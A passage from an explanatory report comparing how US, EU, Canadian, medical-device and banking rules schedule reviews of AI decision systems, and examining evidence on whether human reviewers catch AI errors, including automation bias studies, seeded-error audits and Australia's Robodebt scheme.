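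M-25-21 requires pre-deployment testing and plans that "reflect expected real-world outcomes". The benefits agency could argue that a replay of last year's claims meets this standard, because it compares the system's answers with what happened to those claimants. A replay would have been a weaker fit for M-24-10, because it doesn't reproduce live service conditions. M-25-21 mentions testing in real-world conditions only where it encourages agencies to keep testing the AI they buy.

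An agency often can't see inside a vendor's system. Both memos allow the agency to query the system and observe the answers, or to give the vendor test data and receive the results. A vendor that holds the test data could train on it, and M-25-21 encourages agencies to prevent this.

The memos differ more on pilots. M-24-10 encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing, but it lifted the minimum practices only for choosing a product and for tests in controlled conditions. M-25-21 exempts a pilot from those practices if:

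- it is of limited scale and duration,
- the agency's chief AI officer certifies it and the agency keeps a central record,
- people can opt in or out "when possible", with enough notice to decide, and
- the agency applies the minimum practices "where practicable".

M-25-21 does not define "limited" numerically. An eight-week pilot in one benefits office would clearly qualify. In a two-year pilot on a tenth of all claims, the system would decide about 104,000 claims, and the wording doesn't clearly exclude such a pilot.

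Under Article 60 of the AI Act, a provider may test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before release for up to six months, and may extend the test by up to six more. It must first send a plan to the national authority, and the test generally counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. Participants must give informed consent, except in some police tests, and can withdraw at any time. The provider must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. For a benefits test, this means someone must be able to reopen a refused claim.

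Asking for consent can make a test less representative if people who distrust the agency decline. Only 3% of eligible patients declined in the randomised trial at Penda's clinics in Nairobi, so the problem was small there, but people who depend on an agency for their rent may respond differently.

### A review on a fixed date

M-24-10 required people to review each covered system at least once a year. They had to consider whether the risks, the benefits, the agency's needs and the setting had changed, and test the system again in a real-world context. An agency authority that neither developed nor operated the system had to take part.

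M-25-21 requires "testing and periodic human review", "where feasible". The agency must include a schedule for reassessment in its impact assessment, which also covers the system's purpose, data and risks. M-25-21 sets no maximum interval, so the agency could choose five years. An agency short of staff could also claim that a review wasn't feasible. M-25-21 keeps an independent reviewer for the impact assessment, but not for the periodic reviews.

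Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply with M-24-10, and OMB withdrew the memo four months later, before its yearly review requirement could be tested over a full year. Nobody can therefore show from experience that yearly reviews would have caught faults that looser schedules miss.

US banking has moved in the same direction. Bank examiners used to work from guidance on models that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor, writes that examiners treated this guidance as a rule and cited banks for failing to validate their models every year. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which sets no interval and lets the timing depend on a model's purpose, how often it changes and what data the bank has.

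Banks must still generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need may use it before validation if it adds controls, such as limits on use. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act on unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about both.

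In Canada, departments must monitor outcomes and update the impact assessment "on a scheduled basis", but they write the schedule.

A yearly review is too slow to be the main safeguard for a system that decides 10,000 claims a week. If the error rate rose from 4% to 6% the day after a review, the system would make about 10,000 extra mistakes before the next one. The weekly audit with a cumulative sum would raise an alarm after about 640 extra mistakes on average. The yearly review is more useful for questions that weekly audits don't cover, such as whether the decision threshold still reflects the harm done by a wrong refusal, or whether the agency still needs the system.

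### A review after a change

M-25-21 defines a "significant modification" as an update to the AI, or to the conditions in which an agency uses it, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. It requires agencies to look at the system again after such a change, as M-24-10 did. M-24-10 also required a new real-world test, while M-25-21 lets each agency write its own procedure.

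A new model version would usually count as a change that triggers a review. Moving the decision threshold arguably would too, because the old figures for wrong refusals and wrong payments would no longer describe the system. Changes from outside are harder to handle. If a payroll company switches its file format, the agency hasn't modified anything and may not know about the switch. Reviews triggered by change therefore often depend on monitoring. M-25-21 requires monitoring that can detect changes in the data and the context of use.

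The AI Act requires providers to check a system against the Act's requirements again, in a new "conformity assessment", after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. For most uses outside regulated products, including benefits, providers carry out the assessment themselves.

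US rules for medical devices also treat planned changes differently. A maker normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the maker submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the maker lists the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

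A company that sells X-ray software, for example, could agree in advance to retrain it for a new scanner and release the new version only if sensitivity stays above a stated figure. The company proposes the figure, but the FDA has to accept it before anyone knows the results.

Researchers at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden have built AEGIS, a procedure for such decisions. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία* describes how AEGIS assigns each new version of a medical model to approval, conditional approval, referral to clinicians or rejection. A separate alarm can flag a version already in use. Farhad Abtahi, one of the researchers, explains that makers "lock" most medical AI after approval, so it doesn't learn from new data. Locking prevents unplanned changes to the model, but patients and scanners still change.

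Hospitals also have to notice when a vendor changes the product. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* proposes that each hospital record which version it is running and reassess the system after a new version, an altered data feed, a new device, a shift in the patient population or a redesigned workflow. These proposals have no legal force, but they cover changes that a vendor might never see.

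### A review when results cross a limit

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate. M-24-10 required an agency to stop using AI when its risks exceeded "an acceptable level" and the agency could not reduce them enough. M-25-21 requires a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that isn't "performing at an appropriate level". The agency decides what is acceptable or appropriate. The Federal Reserve likewise refers to each bank's own performance thresholds and suggests that a bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild a model whose results persistently fall outside them.

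The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand, and to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. It doesn't specify a minimum accuracy, so a provider that declares 90% and one that declares 96% could both comply. But a provider that declares 96% and later measures 94% has a discrepancy to explain. M-25-21 is less strict with agencies, because they may support their claims of benefit with "qualitative analysis" instead of figures.

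Once an EU system is in use, the Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, under a written post-market monitoring plan. The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, so this duty is only as specific as those instructions. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

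M-25-21 is stricter about missing safeguards than about poor results. An agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use that doesn't follow the minimum practices, so even a highly accurate system has to stop if it lacks an impact assessment. The agency can keep using a mediocre system that has all the required documents, as long as it considers the system's performance appropriate.

### A review after an incident

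The AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate and assess the risk. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately.

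One wrongful refusal caused by a duplicate pay record probably wouldn't qualify, but a system that refused eligible claimants from one ethnic group far more often than others probably would, if this amounted to unlawful discrimination. The agency would have to compare thousands of claims to detect this pattern, so the 15 days for reporting it might not begin until after a system review.

Neither US memo sets a deadline of this kind. M-24-10 required agencies to respond to new risks no matter how they discovered them, and M-25-21 requires "appropriate mitigations". In the US, medical device makers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury to the FDA, whether or not the device contains AI.

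### When the rules require a person to see a single decision

M-24-10 required agencies to identify decisions that AI could not make without additional human oversight. M-25-21 requires oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". It also requires agencies, "when appropriate", to give people harmed by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Under M-25-21, the warehouse worker whose duplicate pay record pushed his score to 0.78 might have no human involved in his case until he contested the refusal.

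Canada's directive is more specific. It lets the system decide alone at levels I and II but requires a person to make the final decision at levels III and IV. At those higher levels, the department also needs a contingency plan in case the system is unavailable. A delayed payment that the department can correct within weeks might belong at level II, while a refusal that causes a family to lose its home might belong at level III or IV. The department's answers to the questionnaire therefore help determine whether a person makes the final decision on a claim.

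The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can interpret, override and stop them. Deployers must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum work. None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

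The four triggers for system review compare as follows:

| Rule | Date | Change | Measured limit | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies, 2024 memo (withdrawn) | At least yearly | New real-world test | Agency decides | No deadline |
| US agencies, 2025 memo | Agency decides | Agency writes the procedure | Agency decides | No deadline |
| EU AI Act | Provider's monitoring plan | New assessment if substantial | Provider decides | Report in 2, 10 or 15 days |
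| Canada's directive | Department decides | Updated impact assessment | No figure | No deadline |
| US medical devices | No fixed interval for AI | New clearance for significant changes outside the agreed plan | Maker proposes, FDA accepts | Usually 30 days |
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Bank decides | Bank decides | Bank decides | No deadline |

### What US agencies had done by the deadline

M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

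The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 high-impact systems in use. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage, which exempted them. The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or ended every noncompliant use, and listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from documents. NASA claimed to have proper safeguards for its single high-impact system, but its inventory showed that the monitoring procedures and independent review were unfinished. Neither of the State Department's two remaining high-impact entries included information about an appeals process.

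The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These reclassifications may well be right, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But OMB had made them easier. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could take a system out of a presumed category, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, another official can do it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing. Both memos require the agency to publish a summary of each such decision and its justification.

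Under M-25-21, a chief AI officer may waive a required practice if following it would increase the overall risks or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew the waiver every year and publish a summary. FedScoop found only one waiver in use, at the Department of Energy. It covered the independent review of a document-search tool that the department didn't class as high-impact. The National Law Review reports that the National Archives will grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

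The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no updated inventory and did not answer FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. It also runs one of the most controversial systems, Mobile Fortify, an app that officers use to identify people from photographs. These departments may have done the work, but the public couldn't tell.

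Most of this evidence comes from the agencies themselves. A completed field for "ongoing monitoring" doesn't show how many cases anyone checked or what they found.

### Evidence from medical AI

Medicine has a longer record, which suggests that tests beyond the legal minimum are rare. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) covers every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Its researchers searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for evidence on each device. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials and found that only three had been tested on outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions.

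TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* notes that under 510(k), the FDA's usual route to clearance, a maker has to show only that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Industry led 32 of the 34 trials the search found, and their designs focused on accuracy. The search may have missed studies that didn't name the device clearly, but a few dozen more would still leave most devices without a trial. The researchers want the FDA to require makers to register a prospective trial before clearance for all but the lowest-risk class of device. The FDA has published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that includes possible approaches to monitoring them after release, and it took comments until 19 October 2026.

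There is less evidence on oversight after launch than on proof of benefit. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the system once it was in use. Yesil concludes that oversight ends when the software goes live.

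That conclusion is too strong. A study can leave out an arrangement that exists, particularly if it mainly examines the model's performance. Yesil doesn't say who wrote the review or how they chose the 12 studies, so readers can't easily check whether the studies reported every arrangement or were representative. Even if they did and were a random sample, there would still be a 5% chance of finding no formal oversight among the 12 if 22% of all projects had it. The result does show that researchers seldom describe such arrangements, so other hospitals have few examples to follow.

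### Fixed numbers or discretion?

The strongest reason for a fixed interval is that outsiders can check it. If an agency told a journalist that it last reviewed its system two years ago, the answer would have revealed a breach under M-24-10, but it may be consistent with the agency's own schedule under M-25-21. Officials who expect an embarrassing result also have a reason to delay a review, and they can do so if the rule lets them choose the date.

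The April 2026 deadline offers some support for fixed dates. Several agencies published updates within a week or two of it, and the Department of Veterans Affairs withdrew four systems. But the label changes happened in the same period, and some departments published nothing. A fixed date seems to prompt action, though that action may be paperwork.

There is a good case for discretion where systems differ. The Federal Reserve argues for matching the effort to the risk, so that a bank puts more work into a model that drives large decisions than into one that hardly matters. A uniform test could take a lot of staff time. If each of the 90 high-impact systems at Veterans Affairs needed a yearly test on 850 cases, at three hours a case, the work would occupy about 130 people full time. Some of those systems probably handle fewer than 850 cases a year.

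A legal maximum for the error rate would have worse problems. If the limit were 5% and the benefits agency's system got 6% of claims wrong, the agency could lower that rate by no longer counting underpayments as errors. It could also send all the difficult claims to caseworkers, even if they did worse on those claims than the system. In a seaside region where many people have irregular work, the system might get 10% of claims wrong and caseworkers 12%. A fixed limit would then force the agency to return to having caseworkers decide the claims, which is less accurate.

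These objections apply much less to review intervals, reporting deadlines and the duty to write down a threshold in advance. Legislators can set these requirements without knowing the right error rate for benefit claims or X-rays. A sensible rule could fix them and let operators choose their own limits, as long as they publish those limits and their reasons. Small or low-risk systems could have longer intervals between reviews.

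A yearly test would add little work for an agency that already monitors its system properly. An agency that audits 400 claims a week checks 20,800 a year, so another 850 would add about 4%. The burden would be much greater for an agency that does no audits, but such an agency also knows the least about how many of its decisions are wrong.

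## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Laws and agency rules that send a claim to a person rely on that person to notice when the system's answer is wrong. Suppose 60% of the week's 400 errors, or 240, are in claims that go to caseworkers, and caseworkers catch 60% of those. They correct 144 errors and miss 96. The other 160 errors never reach them, so 256 wrong decisions go out.

The agency could reduce the 256 remaining errors by improving its reviewers or by showing them more claims. The number would fall to 208 if caseworkers caught 80% of the errors they saw instead of 60%, or if they still caught 60% but saw 80% of all errors. The second option costs more because caseworkers would have to review about twice as many claims. When the agency sorts claims by certainty, as in the earlier table, the riskiest 1,500 or so contain 240 errors and the riskiest 3,000 contain 320.

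*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar process for SNAP, the US food-aid programme. When people reviewed only the cases that AI had flagged, 17 jurisdictions met the error target if reviewers fixed 60% of the real errors in those cases, and 21 did if they fixed all of them. When people also reviewed unflagged cases in the ordinary way, the figures were 24 and 27. So in the simulation, adding ordinary review of unflagged cases helped more jurisdictions meet the target than fixing every error in the flagged ones did.

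### Ability and readiness to object

A catch rate alone doesn't measure skill, because a caseworker who changed every answer would catch every error. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the readiness to object. Take three caseworkers who could each review the 1,500 riskiest claims, of which 240 have wrong answers:

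| Caseworker | Wrong answers caught | Right answers changed | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors left in all 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 40% | 0.5% | 96 | 6 | 310 |
| Moderate | 60% | 2% | 144 | 25 | 281 |
| Suspicious | 80% | 7% | 192 | 88 | 296 |

All three have about the same ability. The usual measure is

*d*′ = *z*(share of wrong answers caught) − *z*(share of right answers changed)

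where *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Here *d*′ is about 2.3 in every row, and only the readiness to object differs. A caseworker who caught 80% of errors and spoiled only 2% of right answers would have a *d*′ of 2.9 and leave 233 errors.

A memo telling staff to be more critical moves them to a lower row of the table, which may or may not reduce the total. To raise *d*′, the agency has to give staff something that helps them tell correct outputs from wrong ones, such as time to phone an employer about a duplicate pay record.

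### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was an AI's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

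| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare readings made with correct AI suggestions to readings made with incorrect ones, rather than readings with and without AI, so some of the gap could come from differences between the scans. *Augmentation or erosion?* also notes that the AI system was simulated, so the study measures how people respond to advice presented as coming from AI, rather than to a real product.

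AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a British study, published in July 2026, in which ten readers judged a set of scans alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked at those scans slightly less closely. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues.

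But the readers sometimes overruled the AI. On 14 healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. They called fewer women back for more tests on both kinds of scan, which looks more like reluctance to call women back than a loss of ability. The tool's low scores may have reassured them. One healthy scan carried three marks that scored only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the number of readers who wrongly marked it fell from six to two. The study was a small pilot in which the AI was wrong on 28 of 60 scans, far more often than a clinic would see, so the 32-point drop is not a forecast for routine screening.

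Results from other experiments vary widely. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a study in Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated the scan normal in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

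Errors in text are hard to catch too. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises a 2025 study in which doctors handled AI-drafted replies to patients and missed, on average, two thirds of the drafts that contained errors. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the doctors caught harmful omissions about as often as false statements. In benefits work, such an omission might be a refusal letter that leaves out evidence in the claimant's favour.

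People defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The review adds that showing the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases trust in a wrong answer. A caseworker can check a duplicate pay record with one phone call, but she can't check a score built from 40 weak indicators that way.

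### Rare errors and short reviews

Reviewers also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues showed this in 2005 by asking people to search cluttered images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Carelessness isn't the only explanation. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should object only when the evidence favours "wrong" by more than (1 − *p*)/*p* to 1. For a caseworker with a *d*′ of 2.3, the usual bell-curve model gives these catch rates:

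| Share of outputs that are wrong | Evidence needed to object | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 to 1 | 67% |
| 4% | 24 to 1 | 41% |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 20% |

So improving a system can make its reviewers look worse, even if they try just as hard. An agency can counteract this by making clear to caseworkers that missing a wrongful refusal is much worse than changing a correct decision, so they should object on weaker evidence.

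Reviewers also put in less effort. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on AI in software security, cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people become complacent when they supervise a machine that is usually right. The complacency affected experts as well as novices and persisted despite training and instruction, but vigilance recovered when the machine's reliability varied.

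Workload also limits what reviewers can catch. Reviewing 1,500 claims a week at half an hour each takes 750 hours, or about 20 full-time caseworkers. If the agency employs ten, each claim gets 15 minutes, which may be enough to reread the file but not to contact an employer. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, observes in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

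*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how well a language model, rather than a human reviewer, caught errors with a limited number of lookups. Researchers planted errors in financial briefs, and the model caught 32% of the faulty briefs when it could look up one figure, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. Human reviewers' catch rates would differ, but they can't reliably catch an error in a record they have no time to open either.

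### Overriding a machine for the wrong reasons

A reviewer who often disagrees with an AI system may be no better than one who never does. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

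Members of the public first did a five-minute adding task and decided how much of a small loan to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people, chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to, and earned more if that person had done well. About a third had no AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

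The professionals followed the fair and generic AIs equally often. Even when an AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The advice still affected the outcome. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

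The professionals rejected nearly half of the AI's clear recommendations, but they didn't single out the discriminatory AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. The experiment was a poor test of whether professionals *can* correct discrimination, because it paid them for picking strong performers and not for being fair. However, real employers often do much the same. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair.

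### When people and machines do better together

Wrong advice does harm, but most advice from a good system is right. Suppose an AI misses one cancer in ten, and readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as in the British study. Readers will still find more cancers overall if the AI raises their sensitivity on the other 90% of cancers by more than 0.1 × 32 / 0.9, or 3.6 points. Serious automation bias is therefore compatible with a net benefit like the increase in cancers found in the Swedish MASAI trial.

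*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports a gain of this kind. Radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and were better at telling which ones had cancer when they used AI. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), there were 12 radiologists, and their sensitivity was 81.7% alone and 87.2% with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading times were about the same with and without AI.

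A study of court work is closer to the benefits example. When a person sued for a debt never responds, a court can rule against them by default, but someone should still check the creditor's papers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that supports its findings with citations. With the tool, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took over 25% less time on each requirement. They made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance owed and 48% fewer when checking the debtor's address. The citations probably helped because they let reviewers check a finding against its source instead of trusting it.

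In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, heart specialists who worked with a language model called AMIE made fewer errors overall. The specialists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, and the researchers conclude that specialists usually identify such statements. But the 6.5% figure comes from the specialists' own reports, so it leaves out any false statements they missed.

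### What a low override rate means

The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change. Agencies often rely on it because they can read it straight from their logs. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British family doctors, including 141 who use AI to write up consultations. Of these 141, 41% said they corrected nearly all the documents and 16% said they corrected 10% or fewer. Doctors in the second group may have better software, or they may read less carefully.

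The benefits agency would face the same puzzle if caseworkers changed 30 of the 1,500 answers they reviewed, an override rate of 2%. Two very different situations could explain it:

| | Good system, attentive reviewers | Poor system, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among the 1,500 | 30 | 240 |
| Share caught | 90% | 12% |
| Errors corrected | 27 | 29 |
| Right answers changed | 3 | 1 |
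| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors missed | 3 | 211 |
| Catches if the agency adds 50 seeded errors | About 45 | About 6 |

A seeded error is a known wrong output that the agency hides among real ones. Airports use the same idea when software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The benefits agency could do it like this:

1. Take closed claims whose right answers an audit has established, and change the identifying details.
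2. Give some of them a wrong answer of a kind that real audits have found, such as a refusal based on a duplicate pay record. Leave others with the right answer, to measure how often caseworkers object wrongly.
3. Mix these claims into the normal queue so that caseworkers can't recognise them.
4. Block any letter or payment that would result.
5. Tell caseworkers afterwards which errors they caught and missed.

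If caseworkers catch 60% of 50 seeded errors, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. With 200 seeded errors, it is about seven points. For one caseworker who has seen ten, it is about 30, so managers shouldn't use such results to discipline individuals.

Once the agency knows its catch rate and how often caseworkers change right answers, it can use the override rate to estimate the share of answers that are wrong. The formula is the same one used to correct an AI grader's marks. If the override rate is 11.3%, the catch rate is 60% and caseworkers change 2% of right answers, the estimated share of wrong answers is (0.113 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02), or 16%.

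All this depends on seeded errors being about as hard to catch as real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best one caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting passages rather than inserting mistakes. An agency that seeds only wrong figures could therefore fail to notice that its reviewers are poor at spotting missing documents. Litvak also acknowledges that nobody knows how his errors compare with those in real papers.

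Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on seeded ones. If a blind audit finds that caseworkers miss 40% of the system's real errors but only 20% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 2. Either the seeded errors are too easy or caseworkers share the system's blind spots. In both cases, the catch rate on seeded errors overstates how well caseworkers catch real ones.

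### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015, Australia's welfare agency used an automated process, later known as Robodebt, to claim back benefits. The process, which involved no machine learning, compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, it could spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the result.

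The calculation fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost his job, and claimed benefits in the second half while correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging spreads his earnings over the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

Staff used to investigate such mismatches and could ask employers for records. Under Robodebt, the agency cut most of that work and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes years after they had thrown away their payslips.

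People could appeal, and in 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The agency neither challenged his rulings in a higher court nor stopped the scheme, treating his finding about the method as if it applied only to a few individuals. The government did not concede that a debt based on averaging was unlawful until November 2019, in a Federal Court case. In 2020 it promised to refund about A$721 million for some 470,000 debts. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

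A caseworker with the authority to phone employers would have caught many of these errors one at a time. But the rule was faulty, so one review of the system after the first tribunal ruling could have prevented far more.

### Does a human reviewer make a bad system look safe?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 40 such policies and finds two flaws. First, people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. Second, as a result, requiring oversight that doesn't work gives officials and the public a false sense of security and legitimises systems that agencies shouldn't be using. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the human reviewer, and a vendor can blame the reviewer for missed mistakes.

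Green's own experiment with Yiling Chen, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), supports the first claim. People made pretrial decisions with and without a computer's risk score. The score didn't make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions. In *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, Green and Kak (2021) note the irony that agencies introduced algorithms to make up for human weaknesses, then asked humans to make up for those of the algorithms.

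In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) take the other side of the argument. They treat oversight as something an organisation can design, staff and evaluate, and judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They accept that oversight easily fails, and warn that poor designs create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They see this as a reason to specify who monitors what, with which tools and how much time.

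The court study supports them, because reviewers did better with a tool that made checking easier. The first flaw Green describes is therefore too broad as a general claim about human ability. His criticism of the policies is stronger, because a rule that requires a reviewer but no evidence that the reviewer catches errors permits both review with the court's tool and review that approves everything. Green would require agencies to show beforehand that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and to put both to public review. Walter (2023) likewise argues for using human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in that case.

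The benefits agency would measure its caseworkers' catch rate during the pilot and publish it. If they caught only 12% of seeded errors, the agency could no longer defend an automatic refusal by saying that a person had checked it.

### Which remedies have been tested

Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. Warning reviewers about it is easy, but a warning will probably achieve little alone if complacency resists training and instruction, as Parasuraman and Manzey found.

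Having the caseworker record her own judgement before she sees the system's output has better support. Once she has read "refuse", she tends to look for reasons to refuse, and her mistakes become more like the system's. Ghanem cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the design made them decide first. But the caseworker then has to decide the claim from scratch, so the system saves her little time.

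The agency could use this method on a random tenth of referred claims. If caseworkers disagreed with the system on 14% of these but overrode only 3% of the others, the agency would have good evidence that seeing the output was discouraging them from objecting.

Seeded errors are a proven way to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, and the study of doctors' replies to patients relied on them. Whether they also improve reviewing is less certain. The finding that vigilance recovers when a machine's reliability varies suggests that regular seeding should help. Seeding also gives reviewers the feedback that Gaudeul and colleagues' participants said they lacked. But it makes errors more common, so if a large share of the queue is seeded, the measured catch rate will be higher than the rate on an ordinary day.

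The case for limiting the number of claims per reviewer is mostly arithmetic. If a proper review takes half an hour, a caseworker can do 15 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, so one who is expected to do 40 can't review them all properly. Ghanem hypothesizes that at high volumes, auditing a sample of automatic decisions will catch a larger share of errors than having people approve every one, and he describes how to test this.

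Reviewers also need the authority to reject an answer without harming their own record, and to stop the system when they see the same fault repeatedly. Formal authority may not be enough, because the professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed were unwilling to challenge their organisation's guidelines and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Ghanem recommends stop drills, which measure how long the organisation takes to halt the system. In the benefits agency, a caseworker who found a third duplicate from the same payroll company in one morning could suspend all refusals that rely on that company's data, and a drill would show whether the suspension took ten minutes or three days.

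## How do testing and review work for chatbots and AI agents?

The benefits system gives one of two answers on each claim, and an investigator can usually find out whether it was right. A chatbot on the agency's website would write a different reply to every claimant, and an AI agent clearing a backlog would use software tools to take many steps on each claim. The agency would still need tests, samples, thresholds and reviewers. But it would first have to decide what counts as an error, and its staff could review only a tiny part of what these systems do.

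### Replies with no single right answer

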